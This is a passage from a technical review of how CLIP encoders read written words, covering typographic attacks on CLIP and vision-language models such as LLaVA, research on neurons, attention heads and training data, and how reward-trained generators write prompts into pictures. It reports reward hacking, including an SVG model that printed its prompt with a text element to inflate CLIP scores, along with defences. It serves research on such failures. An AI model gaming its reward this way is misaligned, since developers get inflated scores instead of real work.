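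Many language models that answer questions about images use a CLIP encoder to process the image. The LLaVA models in the SCAM tests all use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels. That encoder alone scored only 33.9 per cent on photographs with handwriting. When asked to choose between the same two labels, LLaVA scored 58.4 per cent with a language model of 7 billion parameters, 58.0 with 13 billion and 84.9 with 34 billion. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the question made little difference. GPT-4o lost under 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 about 8, but their image encoders aren't public.

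So the weakness carries over, but a stronger language model can make up for much of it. This also means the encoder's output still contains information about the object. A plain similarity score uses that information poorly because it reduces everything to one angle.

It is harder to show that the encoder is the cause. Westerhoff and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with an encoder that, when tested alone, had lost only 25 points, compared with 65 for OpenAI's. The new LLaVA scored 45.5 per cent on photographs with handwriting, worse than the original's 54.7. It also did worse on clean photographs. The trial used one small language model and no tuning, so it is weak evidence of how a well-matched encoder would perform.

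Work from 2026 gives better evidence because it changes the encoder without retraining the language model. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that intervening on the parts of the encoder that carry written words substantially improved several language models' answers to questions about images with misleading text. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, tested a similar intervention on five versions of CLIP and four sets of attacks. It improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9 per cent and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by about 1 per cent at most. The intervention could not have had this effect if the encoder had lost all information about the object.

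### From a changed label to a higher reward

In a typographic attack the word is wrong and the aim is to change a label. A generator that writes its prompt into a picture uses the right word, and the aim is a higher score. Let $x$ be a photograph, $x'$ the same photograph with a word added, $o$ the object's label and $w$ the written word. If the object's label was ahead before the attack, the answer changes when

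$$\big[s(x',w)-s(x,w)\big]+\big[s(x,o)-s(x',o)\big]>s(x,o)-s(x,w)$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the written word's gain and the object label's loss. For a generator with the prompt $w$, only the gain matters.

Accuracy doesn't measure how much a written word raises its own similarity score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a clock has a similarity of 0.28 to "clock" and 0.20 to "taxi". Adding a note that reads "taxi" might change these to 0.25 and 0.26, or to 0.20 and 0.21. The answer becomes "taxi" in both cases, but the score for "taxi" rises by 0.06 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Accuracy can also miss a large rise. If the score for "taxi" rose from 0.10 to 0.20 while "clock" stayed at 0.28, the attack would count as a failure even though the reward for "taxi" had doubled.

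Percentages can also make an effect look larger than it is. In the example Westerhoff and colleagues use to explain their test, a clock with a "taxi" note is classified as 87.6 per cent taxi and 12.4 per cent clock. If they used the usual logit scale of 100, the image's similarities to the two labels differ by only $\ln(87.6/12.4)/100\approx 0.02$.

Some of the evidence also applies to reward hacking. A clock with the word "taxi" next to it is the kind of picture that a reward-hacking generator might produce for the prompt "a taxi", and the attacks show that encoders respond to the meaning of such words. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple classifier could recover the written word from the final layer with over 99 per cent accuracy in every CLIP model tested. A word represented this clearly could well affect similarity to the prompt, though the classifier's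 accuracy doesn't show by how much or in which direction.

The attacks are much less informative about pictures that already match the prompt. Writing "clock" next to a clock doesn't count as an attack, because CLIP's label is correct with or without the word. Yet a generator that can draw the object might still earn a higher reward by adding its name. The attacks also use single words or short phrases, while a prompt may be a long sentence, and one written noun covers only part of it.

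Wang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the word was already similar to the photograph, as a prompt usually is to the pictures a generator makes for it. But this would happen even if every word gained the same amount, because a word that starts closer to the top label needs a smaller gain to overtake it.

A study of robots is closer to the reward setting. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) had a robot fetch an object, such as a cup, in a simulated home with stickers bearing the object's name placed around the rooms. The robot accepted an object as the goal if the cosine similarity between its image and the goal's name passed a fixed threshold. The stickers therefore had to raise the wrong object's score for the goal's name, as prompt-word rendering would. The attack succeeded in 67.8 per cent of 59 episodes, selected from 1,199. The robot often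 failed without any attack, so Iranmanesh and Liu kept only the episodes in which they could attribute a failure to the stickers. A success shows that the score passed the threshold, but not how much it rose.

### Measuring the score itself

A simple, direct test would print a prompt's words on two pictures, one that matches the prompt and one that doesn't, and record how much each picture's similarity to the prompt changes. Printing an unrelated word at the same size on other copies would show how much of the change comes from lettering in general. The most important comparison is whether the mismatched picture with the words scores higher than the matching picture without them.

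SCAM could already supply the half of the comparison in which the added word doesn't match the photo. This only requires comparing how similar the clean and typed copies of each photo are to the attack word. Westerhoff and colleagues had to compute these similarities, but they report only accuracies in their tables. Nobody appears to have published the full comparison.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, made the nearest measurement, in the opposite direction. They took LAION-2B images with text in them, kept each caption fixed, and erased either the words that also appeared in the caption or all the text. As a control, they erased areas of other images' text from the same pictures. The scores come from OpenAI's ViT-B/32:

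| Version of the image | Mean similarity to the caption |
|---|---|
| Original, with text | 0.3358 |
| Random areas erased | 0.3341 |
| Caption's own words erased | 0.2993 |
| All text erased | 0.2974 |

The caption's own words therefore accounted for about 0.035 of the score, or a tenth of it. Erasing the rest of the text as well made almost no further difference.

A gain of this size would be large enough to push a generator towards pictures with prompt words. In the earlier model of training pressure, where such pictures start at 1 per cent of the output, a bonus of 0.035 at a pressure of $\lambda=200$ would raise their share to about 92 per cent. The gain is also nearly half of the total rise that Liang, Zhang and Yang obtained by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on CLIP similarity, though they may have used a different CLIP.

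The 0.035 figure is probably too high for ordinary pictures. LAION discarded every pair that OpenAI's CLIP scored below 0.28, so some of these images are in the collection only because their lettering raised their scores to the cutoff. Many are posters, book covers and advertisements whose captions are partly about the text, so erasing a book's title removes something the caption correctly describes. Some images scored higher after the text was erased. All of the images came from the web with their captions, so the test can't measure how much a prompt's words would add to the score of a picture of something else.

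*Not Just Text* approaches that case through image generators that take a picture as input. When the input had the word "hat" written on it, the similarity between the generated image and "hat" rose by an average of 0.058 across four generators. Text at 10 points added only 0.002, but text at 15 points added 0.046, which suggests that a word has to be readable to have much effect. The word's position hardly mattered, and the three nouns tested had much more effect than the adjectives and verbs. But these scores are for newly generated pictures, and a generator may have responded to the word by drawing a hat, which would justify the higher score.

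Lin and colleagues also printed common words and phrases on plain backgrounds and measured how similar each image was to its own text. They concluded that the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B is more biased towards written text than OpenAI's ViT-B/32. SCAM ranks the same two encoders the other way round, with OpenAI's more vulnerable by 14 points on handwriting and 23 on typed words. The two encoders may have different ranges of similarity, so the results may not actually conflict. Still, a developer who picked an encoder for its good SCAM result might end up with one that rewards written prompt words more. It is also unclear how strongly preference models such as PickScore and HPS respond to lettering, because SCAM doesn't cover them and fine-tuning on human choices could have reduced the response or left it intact.

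## How CLIP reads: studies of its neurons, attention heads and training data

CLIP encoders of the same size differ widely in how easily a written word misleads them, so the weakness probably isn't an unavoidable result of the architecture. Researchers have looked for its source in the parts of the image encoder that represent written words and in the images and captions used for training. For a reward, the main question is whether the encoder represents written words separately from what the picture shows, because if it does, a developer could remove the bonus for lettering and keep the rest of the score.

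### Words and things in the same neurons

The earliest evidence that CLIP reads words in images came from units that Goh and colleagues called multimodal neurons, which respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The activity of such a unit doesn't show whether an image contains the thing or its name.

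This evidence is correlational, since it shows what activates a unit but not how the unit affects CLIP's answer. Goh and colleagues' typographic attacks don't show that effect either, because they altered the photographs rather than the units and could have worked through other parts of the encoder.

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) compared photographs with pictures of class names printed on plain backgrounds, using only the image encoder of ViT-B/32. The right word was the closest match for 10.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs, where chance is 0.1 per cent, and for 15.6 per cent of photographs of 365 kinds of place, where chance is about 0.3 per cent. Ordinary classification with the text encoder scored 56.7 and 37.3 per cent on the same two sets. A picture of the word "playground" therefore gets a vector somewhat like that of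 a photograph of a playground, but the resemblance is fairly weak.

### Reading without meaning

Materzyńska and colleagues then asked whether CLIP has to know a word in order to read it. They made pictures of 20,000 English words and of 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters. CLIP had to match each picture to its text among 20,000 candidates, and each text to its picture:

| Strings | Picture to text | Text to picture |
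|---|---|---|
| Real words | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Nonsense | 61.8% | 79.2% |

Guessing would succeed once in 20,000 attempts. CLIP had almost certainly never seen most of the nonsense strings, so it must have matched them by their letters. CLIP did better on real words, perhaps because it had seen them before or because their meaning helped.

The test compares image vectors with text vectors, as a CLIP-based reward does, so the result also applies to the reward. For most nonsense strings, a picture of the string scores higher with that string than with any of the other 19,999. A generator given the prompt "vfnpcd" has nothing to depict, and writing the letters in the image is an effective way to raise its score.

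### The spelling subspace

If CLIP handles letters separately from objects, some directions in its vector space should mainly encode letters and others mainly objects. Materzyńska and colleagues searched for both using a projection, a matrix $W$ that maps CLIP's 512-number vectors to shorter ones. The similarity between an image vector $v$ and a text vector $c$ then becomes $\cos(Wv,Wc)$.

To train $W$, they took an ImageNet photograph $x$ with its label $o$ and picked a random string $w$. They also made a picture $t$ of the string alone and a copy $x'$ of the photograph with the string printed on it. Let $\ell(a,b)$ be CLIP's contrastive loss for matching $a$ to $b$ after projection. The "learn to spell" projection minimizes

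$$L_{\text{spell}}=\underbrace{\ell(t,w)+\ell(x',t)+\ell(x',w)}_{\text{match the lettering}}-\underbrace{\big[\ell(x,o)+\ell(x',x)+\ell(x',o)\big]}_{\text{match the scene}}+\gamma\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$$

The "forget to spell" projection reverses the signs of the two groups and keeps the last term. That term pushes the rows of $W$ to have unit length and be at right angles to one another, so $W$ keeps some directions unchanged and drops the others. Each projection worked best with four of the six losses. The spelling version used all three lettering losses and one scene loss, and the forgetting version used all three scene losses and one lettering loss. Half of the training strings were English words and half were nonsense.

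To find out how many dimensions are needed to represent spelling, Materzyńska and colleagues trained the spelling projection with 32 to 512 dimensions, in steps of 32. They used only the loss that matches images of strings to the same strings as text. Retrieval of nonsense strings was best at 64 dimensions and got steadily worse above and below that. At 512 dimensions, the projection can only rotate the space, so its accuracy stayed close to CLIP's.

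These roughly 64 dimensions, the spelling subspace, are enough to tell strings apart, and dropping the rest even helped. The forgetting projection worked best at 256 dimensions. Because the two projections were trained separately, they don't divide the 512 dimensions neatly between them.

The results on held-out strings and ImageNet photographs were:

| Test | CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
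|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to its label | 56.7% | 0.19% | 50.4% |
| Photograph with a string on it, to its label | 33.0% | 0.13% | 40.6% |
| Picture of a real word, to the word | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.39% |
| Picture of a nonsense string, to the string | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.09% |
| Photograph with a real word on it, to the word | 62.6% | 90.3% | 0.18% |
| Photograph with a nonsense string on it, to the string | 48.5% | 84.8% | 0.05% |

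Each projection kept one ability and lost nearly all of the other, which is strong evidence that CLIP's output represents letters and scenes along largely separate directions.

The most relevant result for rewards is plain CLIP's performance on photographs with a real word printed on them. The words were chosen at random, so without the lettering the right word would rank first among the 20,258 candidates about once in 20,000 attempts. With the lettering, it ranked first 62.6 per cent of the time. Printing a word on an unrelated photograph therefore raises the word's similarity to the photograph relative to nearly all other words. The test doesn't measure how much the similarity score itself rises, which would be needed to predict a generator's reward.

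The separation is not complete. Printing a string on the photographs still lowered the forgetting projection's accuracy by almost 10 points, compared with almost 24 for plain CLIP. The lettering may have caused some of that drop by covering part of the object. But the forgetting projection also recovered real words about 15 times as often as nonsense strings, and almost 300 times as often as chance. Plausibly, CLIP encodes a little of a written word's meaning along the same directions as the thing it names, as the multimodal neurons would suggest. A reward that dropped the spelling subspace might therefore still give a small bonus for a written word.

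Forgetting also lowered accuracy on photographs without text by about 6 points. Without the right-angle constraint, the forgetting projection classified only 12.9 per cent of those photographs correctly.

Materzyńska and colleagues trained both projections on digitally printed text, but the effect carried over to real handwriting. On their 180 photographs of objects with misleading handwritten notes, the forgetting projection raised accuracy from 49.4 to 77.2 per cent. On photographs of words cropped from real scenes, a 128-dimensional spelling projection identified the right word among 1,000 candidates 67.7 per cent of the time, close to CLIP's 69.4 per cent.

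### VQGAN+CLIP writes its prompts

Materzyńska and colleagues also connected these directions to what a generator draws. VQGAN is an image generator that builds pictures from a grid of codes. VQGAN+CLIP starts with random codes and adjusts them to maximize the CLIP similarity between the picture and a prompt.

They used 1,000 English words and 1,000 nonsense strings as prompts and scored the pictures with either plain CLIP or one of the projections. With plain CLIP, the pictures for "peas", "time", "focus" and "police" showed both the subject and letters from the word. The spelling projection produced imperfect but legible letters. The forgetting projection produced the subject without the letters, although some pictures still had a writing-like texture that resembled Asian scripts more than the Latin alphabet.

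An OCR program then searched the pictures for words. A word counted as a detection if it covered more than 10 per cent of the picture and shared at least two letters with the prompt. Over all the prompts, the detection rate with the spelling projection differed from plain CLIP's by 25.43 per cent and from the forgetting projection's by 54.92 per cent. If these are percentage points and the spelling projection had the highest rate, plain CLIP's rate was 29.49 points above the forgetting projection's. In that case, at least 29 per cent of the pictures made with plain CLIP contained recognizable letters from the prompt.

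The gap was larger for real words than for nonsense strings. With plain CLIP, nonsense strings were more likely to produce lettering, and the forgetting projection made less difference to them, presumably because they have no visual meaning for the generator to draw instead.

The two-letter rule is lenient, so some detections may be accidental, while the size rule misses small lettering. Both rules apply equally to all three scores, so they should affect the comparison between scores less than they affect each rate. The prompts were also single words, and many, such as "economics" and "internet", are hard to draw. A prompt such as "a fox asleep on a red sofa" includes much more that can be drawn, so the rate for ordinary prompts could be quite different.

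The comparison is still causal, because the generator and the method of optimization stayed the same while the score changed. It shows that CLIP's ability to read caused much of the lettering, and that VQGAN's own tendency to draw letters doesn't fully explain it. The result is unlikely to come from a general loss of legible detail after dropping half of CLIP's dimensions, because the spelling projection dropped even more dimensions and produced more lettering.

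### Dyslexify

A projection acts only on the finished image vector, so it doesn't show how written words get into it. In a vision transformer, each patch of the image has its own vector, and an extra vector, the class token, collects information from the patches. Small units called attention heads copy this information, and each head's weights determine how much it takes from each patch. The final class token becomes CLIP's image vector.

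Hufe and colleagues studied five open CLIP encoders, from ViT-B with 144 heads to ViT-bigG with 576. After each layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the class token, one to identify the object in a photograph and one to identify a word printed on the photograph. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word was low in the first half and then rose sharply. The rises came after the attention layers, and the other layers tended to reduce accuracy slightly. This suggested that attention heads in the second half of the encoder add the information about the word.

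To find the right ones, Hufe and colleagues printed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score. If $A_{h,p}(x)$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on patch $p$ of image $x$, the score is

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{text}}A_{h,p}(x)}{\sum_{p}A_{h,p}(x)}$$

The fraction is the share of the head's attention weight on image patches that falls on the text. In ViT-B, only a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the model. Accuracy for the printed word jumped only after the layers containing these heads. The highest-scoring head also put more weight on patches when ordinary ImageNet photographs contained a watermark or copyright tag, so it didn't respond only to artificially added words.

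Because a high score doesn't prove that a head passes the word on, the Dyslexify defence tests heads one at a time, starting with the highest score. It sets each head's contribution to the class token to zero and measures accuracy on photographs with and without misleading words. The head stays off only if accuracy on the photographs with misleading words improves. The search ends after a run of unhelpful heads, or when keeping a helpful head off would lower total accuracy on normal photographs by a full percentage point, in which case Dyslexify turns that head back on.

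This procedure switched off between 8 heads (in ViT-B) and 29 (in ViT-L and ViT-G). The share ranged from 4.5 to 10.1 per cent of an encoder's heads. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs with a misleading word rose by 17 to 22 percentage points. It rose by 9 to 31 points on three sets of attacks that were not used to select the heads, including handwritten notes. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs changed by less than a point, but ViT-L's accuracy at telling aircraft models apart fell by 1.7 points.

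Hufe and colleagues also gradually shifted the selected heads' weight away from the patches and onto the class token itself, which stops new information from coming in. The more weight they shifted, the less effective the attacks became, and returning it to the patches made the attacks stronger. Because only the heads changed, not the photographs, this is direct evidence that the heads help transmit written words.

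The encoders lost much of their ability to read. ViT-B's accuracy at matching cropped pictures of words to a short list of candidates fell from 55.5 to 25.0 per cent, and the drops across encoders and lists ranged from 8 to 30 points. A reward based on such an encoder would be less useful for prompts that ask for written text.

The selected heads account for most of the effect of written words, but words also seem to reach the class token by other routes. Comparing Dyslexify, which switches off those heads, with a much simpler defence gives a rough idea of how much. Hufe and colleagues used OCR to find the text in each picture and blurred it before the encoder processed the picture. For ViT-G, accuracy under attack was 46.7 per cent with no defence, 68.8 with Dyslexify and 79.6 with blurring, so Dyslexify achieved about two thirds of the gain from blurring. For the other four encoders, it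 achieved between 82 and 92 per cent of that gain.

### Sparse features and label-free search

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, looked for written words in components smaller than attention heads. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary. It expanded 768-number vectors inside ViT-B/32 into 49,152 possible features. The aim is for each feature to stand for one recognizable thing, unlike many single neurons.

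In the last layer, they selected features whose average activity was clearly higher on photographs with added words than on the same kind of photographs without them. They then added features that point in similar directions, for a total of 495, or about 1 per cent of the dictionary. Switching these off raised accuracy from 54 to 79 per cent on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, from 66 to 72 on RTA-100 and from 63 to 67 on PAINT, but lowered it by 0.7 points on ImageNet. This fits the findings on attention heads, which could bring in the letters that these features then represent.

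Both methods need examples of attacks or labelled images. In their 2026 study of CLIP's typographic circuits, Liu and colleagues tried to find the heads with less guidance. They trained a separate sparse dictionary for each head in the last fifth of the encoder and scored the heads in two ways.

The Clarity Score is the average similarity among the images that most strongly activate a feature. It is high for a mallard feature, whose images look alike, and low for a lettering feature, whose book covers, watermarks and product labels share little except text. The second score, text attribution, uses gradients to measure how much patches with added text contribute to a feature compared with the rest of the picture. The two scores mostly agreed in the late layers, even though they are computed differently.

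Liu and colleagues stopped the selected heads from taking any information from the patches, and compared the result with Dyslexify. These are average accuracies over five encoders:

| Intervention | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues' set | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
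| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

The label-free methods did better here, but Dyslexify's originally published figures for the same encoders average 68.5, 70.7 and 72.2 per cent on the three sets of attacks. The advantage over those figures is small on RTA-100 and disappears on PAINT. When the Clarity Score chose its heads, the largest encoder also lost 3.3 points on ordinary photographs, which is larger than the average loss. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced this loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the protection.

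As a control, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads for each encoder from the same late layers, each as large as the set chosen by the Clarity Score. On average, suppressing these random sets raised accuracy under attack by at most 7.9 points for any encoder, and lowered it for three of the five. It also did much more damage on ordinary photographs than suppressing the chosen heads. Suppressing the chosen heads beat the best random set for every encoder, though by only 0.2 points for the largest encoder. The choice of heads therefore matters, and the gains don't come just from weakening the encoder's last layers.

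Finding these heads may not require the elaborate dictionaries. Liu and colleagues suppressed each head alone and compared the effect with the head rankings. For the Clarity Score, the rank correlation was 0.71 in ViT-B/16 and 0.40 in ViT-H/14. A simple gradient measure, which uses no dictionary, reached 0.65 and 0.40. Both methods predict a head's effect only moderately well in the larger encoder.

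They also replaced the real words in the attribution test with scrambled letter shapes. The ranking of heads barely changed in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and changed somewhat in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The heads seem to respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms a word. They could still pass on the shapes of particular letters, and some part of the encoder must do so, because CLIP succeeds with nonsense strings.

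The results may not extend to every image encoder. Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure on the encoders of three families of language models that accept images. It raised accuracy slightly in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL and had no clear effect in InternVL3.5. On Gemma 3, applying it to random heads worked about as well as applying it to the chosen ones, except in the hardest test. So far, there is little evidence that rewards built on these newer models have a small group of heads that one could switch off.

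### Captions printed in the training images

These studies locate the ability to read but don't explain why CLIP acquired it. According to the theoretical argument about the contrastive loss, the ability depends on how often training captions repeat words visible in their images. Lin and colleagues measured this for LAION-2B by running OCR on almost 2 billion images and comparing the detected words with each image's caption.

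They found text in 54.6 per cent of the images. In 33 per cent of all images, at least one word of the caption was also printed in the picture. For each pair, they also computed the share of the caption's distinct words that appeared in the image:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|\,\text{caption words}\cap\text{printed words}\,|}{|\,\text{caption words}\,|}$$

The average was 15.4 per cent with exact matching and 30.5 per cent when near matches were included to allow for misread letters. Among images with text, the figures were 28.2 and 55.8 per cent. Exact matching probably gives too low a figure, because OCR misses and misreads words, while near matching may include some words that are merely similar.

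With so much overlap, reading is very useful for matching images to captions. But LAION's makers had used OpenAI's CLIP to filter the images they took from the web. Lin and colleagues also examined CC12M, whose makers filtered web images with rules rather than CLIP. In CC12M, 37.1 per cent of images contained text, and the average overlap was 6.2 per cent with exact matching and 16.8 per cent with near matches. The difference is consistent with CLIP's filter favouring images that have their captions printed in them, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

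This also limits what we can learn from LAION about the original CLIP. OpenAI trained that model on its own unreleased collection, where the overlap could be closer to CC12M's or to LAION's. The filter can explain why later models inherited the tendency to read text, but not how OpenAI's model acquired it.

### Retraining on different captions

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of training data directly by training new CLIP models on different selections from LAION, with the same settings. One comparison used three sets of 12 million pairs: one chosen at random, one with no text in the images, and one with text in every image. With a convolutional encoder, accuracy on ImageNet was 36.0, 40.9 and 12.9 per cent respectively. The model trained only on images with text was the best of the three at matching images of printed words to the corresponding text.

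A second comparison shows that text in the image is not enough to cause the problem. All the selections in it contained 3 million images with text, but they differed in how much of the caption was printed in the picture:

| Share of the caption printed in the image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| At least 30% | 3.1% |
| At least 50% | 2.1% |
| All | 1.2% |

A random selection of the same size gave 20.4 per cent. So a model trained on images with text was nearly as good as one trained on random images, as long as the captions didn't repeat the text. This agrees with the experiment by Bleeker and colleagues, in which printed digits harmed CLIP only when the captions also contained them.

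However, reading ability didn't keep increasing with the overlap between captions and the text in their images. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because captions that appear in full in their images tend to be short, which gives the model fewer words to learn from.

They also selected pairs by how much OpenAI's CLIP score fell when they erased the text from the image. Pairs whose score didn't fall had an average CLIP similarity of 0.319, and a new model trained on them recognized objects in ImageNet with 18.1 per cent accuracy. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had a higher average similarity, 0.376, but a model trained on them reached only 0.9 per cent accuracy.

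These experiments show that the choice of training data affects what a model learns, but they don't isolate the effect of the printed words. Selections with a large overlap probably contain more book covers, posters and slides and fewer photographs of animals and tools, which would reduce accuracy on ImageNet even if the words had no effect. A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same pairs, erasing the caption's words from the images for one model and areas without text for the other.

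At a larger scale, Lin and colleagues removed every LAION image in which OCR found text and trained a CLIP model on 107 million of the remaining pairs. They then compared its similarity scores for pictures of printed words with those of other models:

| Training data | Printed word to its own text | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 107 million LAION pairs without detected text | 0.163 | 52.6% |
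| 128 million unfiltered DataComp pairs | 0.268 | 17.6% |
| 400 million pairs, OpenAI | 0.317 | 63.3% |
| 2 billion LAION pairs | 0.368 | 66.6% |

The text-free model had by far the lowest similarity to printed words and still recognized objects fairly well. Its low score is unlikely to be due to too little data, because the DataComp model was trained on a similar number of pairs and gave printed words a considerably higher score, even though it was much worse at recognizing objects. The removal of text may not account for the whole difference, since Lin and colleagues also selected the text-free model's data for high CLIP scores and attractive images. Similarity ranges can also vary between models, and without the scores for unrelated words it isn't clear how much of the remaining 0.163 comes from reading.

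## Generators that wrote the prompt into the picture

VQGAN+CLIP, which optimizes one picture at a time, wrote words from its prompts into the pictures. Developers now more often train a generator on a reward and then use that generator for every prompt. A few case reports show that trained generators write their prompts into pictures too, but the reports give no rates. One research group has counted prompt words in thousands of pictures from eight models. The models that wrote the most were trained on several rewards, only one of which derives from CLIP, so the counts alone don't show how much of the writing CLIP caused.

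### A model that typed its prompt

The clearest case involves models that draw by writing code. An SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) file is a text file that lists shapes, colours and positions, and a program called a renderer turns it into a picture. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve models that write these files.

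Qwen3-8B, a language model with no image encoder, was trained to draw from text prompts using 16,000 captions of photographs and icons. It received no pictures or finished SVG files to imitate. The model wrote several SVG files for each caption, a renderer drew them, and a reward scored the drawings. One of the rewards tried was CLIP similarity between the caption and the drawing.

SVG has an element for typed text, and the model learned to use it to print the exact prompt on the picture. For the prompt "a fox asleep on a red sofa", this takes one line of code:

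```
<text x="10" y="100">a fox asleep on a red sofa</text>
```

Rodriguez and colleagues call typing the prompt into the drawing a common form of reward hacking in their text-to-SVG training. They report that it inflated similarity scores, especially those based on CLIP, but they don't report how many drawings contained typed prompts or how much the typing added to the score.

In response, they deleted each file's text elements, and any related elements that displayed the prompt, before rendering it, so typing the prompt no longer raised the reward. They also added a large vision-language model to the reward as a judge. Deleting the elements is simple and reliable because the code labels text as text. However, it also removes lettering that a prompt asks for, such as the word on a stop sign, and the model could still build letters from lines and rectangles. It is unknown whether the model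 ever did this. A capital E needs only four rectangles, but curved letters would have been difficult because the trained model had trouble with precise curves.

The models whose results Rodriguez and colleagues report learned only from a vision-language judge, which answered yes-or-no questions about whether the drawing matched the description. They had found CLIP-based rewards ineffective, which they attribute to the drawings' abstract style being far from the natural images CLIP learned from. This mismatch may also help explain why typing the caption into the drawing raised the CLIP reward so much. If CLIP scores a good drawing of a fox barely higher than a bad one, drawing better raises the reward only slightly, and typing a caption easily raises it more.

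Their results partly support this explanation. Training on icon captions raised a judge's rating of icon drawings from 3.77 to 4.13 out of 5, while CLIP similarity (multiplied by 100) rose only from 30.09 to 30.28. Training on photograph captions raised the rating from 2.74 to 3.65 and CLIP similarity from 22.50 to 24.42, so CLIP similarity reflected some of that improvement. The ratings came from a larger model from the same family as the training judge, which could have exaggerated the gains.

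Rodriguez and colleagues used no penalty for departing from the starting model, so only the reward limited how often the generator could write the prompt into its pictures. Their version of GRPO also subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the hack didn't depend on that division, which magnifies trivial differences in score.

Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *RULER* that reusing CLIP and aesthetic scores as rewards for SVG drawings triggers reward hacking, though this doesn't necessarily involve typed text. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model tended to fill shapes with basic named colours such as red and blue when the reward was CLIP similarity, but chose muted colours with SigLIP. This shows that the choice of encoder can affect the whole style of a generator's pictures, though it isn't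 reward hacking in itself.

### Why typing is easier than painting

A language model that writes SVG has the prompt in its input, and the prompt is a natural thing to copy into a text element. The renderer supplies the font, so the words are correctly spelled and legible on the first attempt. The model doesn't need to be rewarded for half-formed letters along the way.

Reinforcement learning also has many chances to find the trick. With 32 captions per step and 16 drawings for each, training scores 512 drawings per step. Suppose that the untrained model types the prompt in one drawing out of 1,000, which is an invented rate. The chance that a given step includes at least one such drawing is

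$$1-0.999^{512}\approx 0.40$$

The chance of at least one typed drawing appearing over ten steps is more than 99 per cent. Each time one appeared, it would probably outscore the other drawings for its caption, and training would make typing more likely.

A diffusion model has no separate mechanism for writing text, so a word appears in its picture only if the right strokes form side by side in the right order. Models often get this wrong even when the prompt asks for specific words. In *StepX-OPD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two open generators on such prompts and compared the text that OCR found in the images with the text requested. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.529 and FLUX.1-dev scored 0.588, where 1 is perfect.

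A generator that can't spell rarely earns a reward for drawing words. *Not Just Text* found that very small lettering added almost nothing to the similarity score. If illegible words also add almost nothing, a diffusion model has to learn to draw words fairly well before a CLIP-based reward can make it draw them more often.

Training on an OCR reward can teach a generator to render text. The text-rendering versions of the same two generators scored 0.924 and 0.942. If a developer combines an OCR reward with a CLIP-based one, the OCR reward might therefore teach the generator to write, while the CLIP-based reward encourages it to add text everywhere.

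### Misspelled turtles and other cases

The best-known example in a diffusion model involves DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method that Black, Janner and colleagues introduced in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Hong and colleagues explain that one of DDPO's rewards has a vision-language model describe the picture and then measures how close the description is to the prompt. The vision-language model was LLaVA. Wang and colleagues recount that a generator trained this way printed the misspelled text "sixx ttutttas" over a picture of eight turtles.

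This reward uses LLaVA's description of the image rather than CLIP similarity, but the smaller LLaVA models in the SCAM tests were also misled by written words. A generator may write a number because drawing exactly six turtles is hard, while a label that roughly reads "six turtles" might be enough for LLaVA to mention six turtles in its description.

This is only one picture, though. Erasing the misspelled label and scoring the picture again would show whether the label raised the reward. If it did, a generator can benefit from writing a word before it can spell it correctly, and the barrier to lettering is lower than the font-size results suggest.

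In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained two much stronger generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. They used two preference rewards, PickScore and their own model built on the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B. They found that some reward models encourage garbled text that the prompt didn't request, but they don't say which ones. The cause could be PickScore, their own model (which isn't based on CLIP), or both. The garbled text also needn't contain any of the prompt's words.

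Ban and colleagues had a vision-language model check each picture for garbled text. If the model found any and the picture's preference reward was positive, they cancelled that reward. Pictures without garbled text earned nothing extra, so the generator could not raise its reward just by passing the check.

Unrequested text isn't always a result of reward training. Wang and colleagues cite work by Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), who asked Stable Diffusion for a photo of a human. Some of the pictures had prominent text, or text in place of a person, and judges marked about 23.7 per cent of the samples as bad. Wang and colleagues also cite TangPoetryBench, a 2026 test whose prompts for poem illustrations explicitly forbid text. Of its 1,280 pictures, 119 contained words from the prompt or garbled characters. A picture with the prompt written in it is therefore weak evidence about a reward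 unless we know how often the generator wrote such text before reward training.

### Counting prompt words

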